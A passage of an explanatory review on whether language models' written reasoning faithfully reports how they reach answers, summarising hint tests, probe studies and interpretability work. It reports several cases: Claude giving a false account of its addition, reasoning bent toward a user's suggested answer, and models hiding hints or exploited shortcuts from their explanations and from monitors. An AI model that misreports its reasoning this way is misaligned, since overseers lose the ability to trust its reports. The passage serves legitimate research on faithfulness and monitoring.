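Alberghi and colleagues attribute the ranking to next-token confidence, the average probability a model gives to the tokens it writes. The depth-first model had the highest confidence and the random-order model had the lowest. In the example, four of the five later depth-first lines extend the line directly above, compared with one of the four later layer-by-layer lines. The training traces also ordered the paths within each layer randomly, so the layer-by-layer model often couldn't predict which path came next.

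Length by itself didn't help. When the researchers wrote every layer-by-layer step twice, the traces became longer than the depth-first ones, but accuracy fell slightly. Repeated lines are very easy to predict and should raise average confidence, so average confidence doesn't fully explain accuracy. Accuracy seems to depend on whether the steps that make progress are predictable. Repeating steps at random did much more harm. The model trained on those traces often got stuck in loops when it always chose the most probable token, and it found the shortest path only 18% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 1 raised this to 81% and shortened its traces from 231 steps to 74.

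The budgets are equal only for training, since a depth-first model writes longer traces every time someone uses it. The main experiments used a three-layer model and an artificial language, so they don't establish that inefficient reasoning is easier to learn in ordinary text.

### Rewarding only the final answer

Imitation teaches a model to reproduce the reasoning traces it is given, including their detours. Reinforcement learning on final answers needs no written solutions, because the model writes its own. Xu and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model this way on 48,000 problems, with 16 attempts at each. An attempt earned one point for a correct answer and one for the right format.

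Guessing parity is right half the time, but careful counting is right more often, so counting still earns more reward. Parity was the slowest of the 12 tasks to learn, but the model reached 98.3% with traces of about 1,700 characters. Qwen3-32B wrote about 6,400 characters, and in an example from Xu and colleagues, it listed and recounted the digits to check its result.

Reinforcement learning can therefore select a short, reliable procedure that nobody wrote out for the model. Some attempts still have to succeed, and this model had already learned from text how to count and explain its steps. The reward doesn't check the steps, so a count that is wrong by two gets the same reward as a correct one. Xu and colleagues didn't train a matching model to imitate written solutions, so their results can't separate the benefit of the reward from the benefit of practising the tasks.

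## Whether explanations report how an answer was reached

A language model's explanation is faithful if it correctly reports how the model reached its answer. An explanation can describe a valid method and convince a reader without being faithful. Neither the next-token loss nor a reward for correct answers measures whether the model's written steps produced its answer.

How far the written text could have influenced the answer depends on the order of events:

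| Order of events | Could the text have produced the answer? |
|---|---|
| The model writes an answer, then an explanation | No, because the answer was already there |
| The model writes reasoning, then an answer | Yes, but the answer can also come straight from the question |
| The model settles on an answer internally, then writes reasoning and the answer | Only by confirming or overturning the answer the model already had |

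A reader who sees only the text can't tell the last two cases apart. Even an explanation written after the answer can be accurate, because later positions can attend to the hidden states that produced the answer. But the model has to learn to use those states to explain how it reached the answer.

### What the loss rewards in an explanation

Suppose that 90% of the people in the training text who explain a two-digit addition say they carried the 1, and the other 10% say they rounded one of the numbers. A model minimizes its expected loss by giving these explanations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, whatever method it uses to add. If it adds in a third way and gives a true description of that method a probability of 0.99, splitting the remaining 0.01 between the two human explanations 9 to 1, its expected loss is higher by ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Two networks that add in different ways would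 therefore learn to give the same explanations.

The human explanation may happen to be true of the model too, but the loss doesn't depend on whether it is. In *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make the more general point that standard training, including reinforcement learning, scores each output separately. Such scores can't measure an explanation's accuracy, which depends on how the explanation relates to the model's other behaviour, such as its answer to the same question without a hint.

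### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found a clear mismatch in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model from the couplet experiment. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. They traced the features behind this answer and found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used only the last digits, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activating a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95.

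When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, the model's reply was that it had used the schoolbook method, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The calculation they had traced was different, although it also involved adding 6 and 9.

An intervention supports their account of the last-digit feature. The feature also helped the model predict 1995 as the year of volume 36 of a journal, counting from 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. They conclude that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data and learned to add by a different process.

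In that example the explanation came after the answer, but Claude's reasoning could also be misleading when it came first. In one problem, Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4. The model can't compute this cosine directly. It wrote 0.8 for the cosine, and the traced features showed that it had got this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to match. On a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

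### Answers that a probe can read before the reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) looks for answers that models settle on before they start to reason. It tests five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question: spotting anachronisms, checking logical deductions, judging whether an action is socially acceptable, and judging whether a statement about sports is plausible.

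Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers averaged the hidden states at the colon for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for "no". Their linear probe measured how closely the hidden state for a new question pointed in the resulting direction. The table gives the probe's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover the five models.

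| Task | Average gain in accuracy from reasoning | Probe AUC | Answers changed when reasoning was removed | Answers changed by incorrect reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.2 points | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | −0.2 points | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 9.4 points | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 points | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

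The probe performed best where reasoning helped the models least. For the last two columns, the researchers took questions the models had answered correctly and replaced the reasoning with either an ellipsis or a version containing a mistake. Most answers stayed the same when the reasoning was replaced with an ellipsis.

Neither result proves that a model had committed to its answer. Without the reasoning, the model could still work out the answer from the question in a single pass. The probe may also detect a property of the question rather than a decision. When Cox and colleagues examined the probe directions, they found general concepts such as "impossible", which imply an answer only when combined with a particular question.

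To test whether these directions affect the answer, the researchers added them to the hidden states at every token the model wrote. This changed more answers than adding random directions of the same size, especially in the two largest models. In one case, a steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and changed its answer to "yes". In another, the model correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then judged that same statement implausible.

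Such cases were a minority. GPT-5-mini, acting as judge, classified a sample of 200 flipped answers. In 47, the argument followed from false premises, and in 40, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. Another 108 had both faults, so much of the steered reasoning was invalid. The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed some answers directly.

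The last column of the table is evidence against a fixed commitment to an answer. When the researchers inserted a mistake that implied the opposite answer, the models often followed it. They did so most on anachronisms, where reasoning had hardly improved their accuracy. These models can apparently get an answer from either the question or the written reasoning. When both lead to the same answer, removing the reasoning changes little, just as Gemma 3 27B could still rhyme when researchers blocked one of its two sources for the rhyme.

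Models trained to reason seem to depend more on what they write. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, the probe did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied larger reasoning models and found that, on easy questions that mostly required recall, a probe could read the final answer long before the text revealed it. Stopping the model early on these questions saved up to 80% of the tokens with similar accuracy, but the saving was at most 30% on difficult science questions because more of the reasoning was necessary. The models backtracked almost exclusively in responses where the probe's reading also shifted sharply, which suggests that backtracking reflected real uncertainty.

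### Hints that the explanation leaves out

Researchers use hints to test whether a model's reasoning reports a known influence on its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches to A when the line is included, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

Turpin and colleagues used an early form of this test in 2023. As nostalgebraist's essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes it, they compared similar questions that differed in a biasing feature. The feature changed the answers, but the explanations didn't mention it. Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes asking models whether one thing is bigger than another, then separately asking the same question with the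 two things swapped. Some models tended to answer "yes" both times or "no" both times, and their reasoning defended each answer.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models were significantly more likely than non-reasoning models to mention hints that had influenced their answers. But they still leave out many. The same year, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended their test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. These rates also depend on the grading method, as three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

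Reasoning models often write a long thinking text before the answer they show the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer suggested by a hint. Words related to the hint appeared in the thinking text but not the answer in 55.4% of cases, and in neither text in 11.8%. These figures are rough because the test counted words such as "pattern" and "source", which can appear for other reasons, and included cases in which the model might have made the same mistake without the hint.

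A hint's effect can be detected before the model starts reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, trained probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using only responses that didn't mention the hint. Before the model had written anything, the probes predicted whether it would switch to the hinted answer about as well as GPT-5 nano could from reading the finished reasoning. GPT-5 nano is a small model, so a stronger one might do better. Another probe could identify the hinted option at the beginning and end of the reasoning but barely in the middle, as if the model returned to the hint when it was about to answer.

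Researchers disagree about what it shows when a model's explanation leaves out a hint that influenced its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers using chain of thought treat it as a way to interpret models, and challenges this assumption. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that an explanation without the hint may be incomplete rather than false. When they replaced reasoning that the hint test had labelled unfaithful with an ellipsis, up to 60% of the answers changed in some settings, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers. They also found that a hint could influence an answer partly through written reasoning that never mentioned it.

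When sampled 16 times on the same question, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor in at least one explanation with a probability of almost 0.9. If each explanation mentions the hint with a probability of only 0.13, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is already 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. A user who reads a single explanation would still miss the hint 87% of the time. When the hint was in metadata, sampling more explanations hardly raised the chance that any of them mentioned it.

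This dispute is partly about what "faithful" means. One test removes the reasoning to see whether the text helped produce the answer, while the hint test checks whether the text reports a particular influence. Reasoning that argues for the professor's answer without mentioning the professor can pass the first test and fail the second.

### When the answer needs the steps

A model can understand a simple clue in one pass, so it doesn't need to write about it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) describes experiments with harder clues. One clue gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin sentence plus 4,002. The sentence has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056. The question was a mathematics problem that the model couldn't solve, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

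METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the model could decipher only by writing out its reasoning. Only three runs plausibly contained neither the steps nor a mention of the clue. As with parity, the model needed the written steps to reach the answer, so a reader could see them.

METR calls this a relaxed form of faithfulness. A model could meet this standard by working through the clue correctly, even if it claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream. Under a stricter standard, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, models weren't reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR also had to use an unusual prompt to make models rely on the clues, and says this may have made them mention the clues more often.

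People who monitor a model may not need a complete account of how it reached an answer. When METR gave OpenAI's o3 the question, the reasoning and the output, but not the clue, o3 detected 99.3% of the answers that came from clues and cleared 96.2% of the genuine solutions.

### Training models to describe themselves

Pres and colleagues propose adding the missing relation to the training objective. For a group of related inputs x and the model's outputs y, training would maximise

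E[φ(x₁, y₁, …, xₙ, yₙ)]

where φ is 0 if the outputs are consistent with one another and −1 if they aren't. One input could be a question with a hint, another the same question without it, and a third could ask the model whether removing the hint would change its answer. A wrong reply to the third would lower the score. A model could also satisfy this objective by giving uselessly cautious answers to everything, so Pres and colleagues recommend combining it with ordinary training.

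In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on questions of this kind. They recorded how the original model's answers changed when they removed a hint or another cue, and turned the results into short written explanations. They then fine-tuned the model on these explanations with the ordinary next-token loss, plus a second term that kept its other behaviour close to the original.

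The model's behaviour still changed slightly during this training, and its explanations changed with it, even though every explanation used in training described the original model. Where the original and trained models behaved differently, the explanations matched the trained model 79% of the time for hints on exam questions, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Without the second term, the explanations fitted the original model better.

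Guo and colleagues also patched hidden states between prompts. Patches that changed the model's answers tended to change its explanations too, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the second term. This suggests that the successful model's explanations used some of the same computation as its answers.

The next-token loss can therefore teach accurate self-description when the training text is about the model itself. These descriptions cover only whether and how an answer would change, whereas an accurate account of how a model adds 36 and 59 would have to describe the calculation. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) comes closer to that goal. It reports that models fine-tuned to describe their own internal procedures did so more accurately than other models trained to describe the same procedures. However, *Enhancing Understanding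 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that training to improve one measure of faithfulness may not improve others.

Some of a language model's self-knowledge may come from simple associations. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with arbitrary words. The model then became better at predicting its own first word, although it wasn't trained to make such predictions. It may have just learned to associate each question with a word, which it could give whether asked to answer the question or to predict how its answer would begin.

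In other experiments, researchers change a model's hidden states to steer it towards a concept, then ask whether it detects anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found a limited ability to detect such changes, strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters usually denied the change even when its hidden states registered it. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with a 0.6% increase in false positives. A model's denial is thus weak evidence that it lacks the information. But detecting an artificial change is much easier to define, and perhaps to learn, than reporting how an ordinary answer was reached.

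### Which stage of training is responsible

Next-token training is probably the main reason Claude falsely says it carried the 1. The training rewards explanations that people would write, whether or not they match the model's own calculation. The left-to-right order isn't the cause, since training a model to fill gaps in the same text would reward the same explanations.

Next-token training is less responsible when reasoning written before an answer fails to report how the model reached it. If the training text contains worked solutions, a model lowers its loss by using the steps whenever they improve its prediction of the answer. The model can still bypass the steps because the architecture always lets it attend directly to the question.

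Later training can make explanations more or less faithful. Rewarding correct answers encourages steps that help to reach them, but does not encourage a model to admit that it used a hint. According to Young's account of experiments by Chen and colleagues, models that learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Training for helpfulness can also favour unfaithful reasoning. Cox and colleagues point out that if a model already has the right answer, it is preferable for it to give that answer even when a mistake in its written reasoning implies a different one.

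*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that models differ widely in how often their answers depend on the steps they write. In mathematics, the figure was 4% for DeepSeek's general-purpose V3.2 and 91% for its reasoning model R1-32B. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and o4-mini showed a similar contrast, at 9% and 88%, but models from xAI and Google didn't fit the pattern. The models compared also differ in ways other than reasoning training, so that training may not explain the whole gap.

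*RFEval* (2026) compares versions of the same model, and its results suggest the opposite. The test alters a model's reasoning and checks whether the rest of the response remains consistent with it. Xiaomi's MiMo-7B scored 59.3% after pretraining, 58.7% after reinforcement learning alone, and 46.3% after supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that reinforcement learning often made reasoning less faithful in models that process images and text.

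The choice of measure can reverse the result within one model family. *RFEval* found that adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered faithfulness in Olmo 3. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much Olmo 3's explanations help an observer predict its behaviour. By that measure, faithfulness was flat or falling late in pretraining, then rose during the training that followed.

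Later training can also create abilities that pretraining didn't. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the circuit that detects injected concepts and found that the base model lacked it. The circuit developed when the model was trained to prefer some responses over others.

No experiment so far has measured how much next-token training and later training each contribute to explanations that misreport how an answer was reached. The best-supported judgement is that next-token training teaches models to give the kinds of explanations people give, while later training has more influence on how much they rely on their written reasoning and what they disclose in it. A direct test would train two copies of one base model, one with rewards for correct answers alone and the other with added rewards for accurate self-description. Researchers could then apply the same hint, removal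 and prediction tests to both copies at every stage of training.
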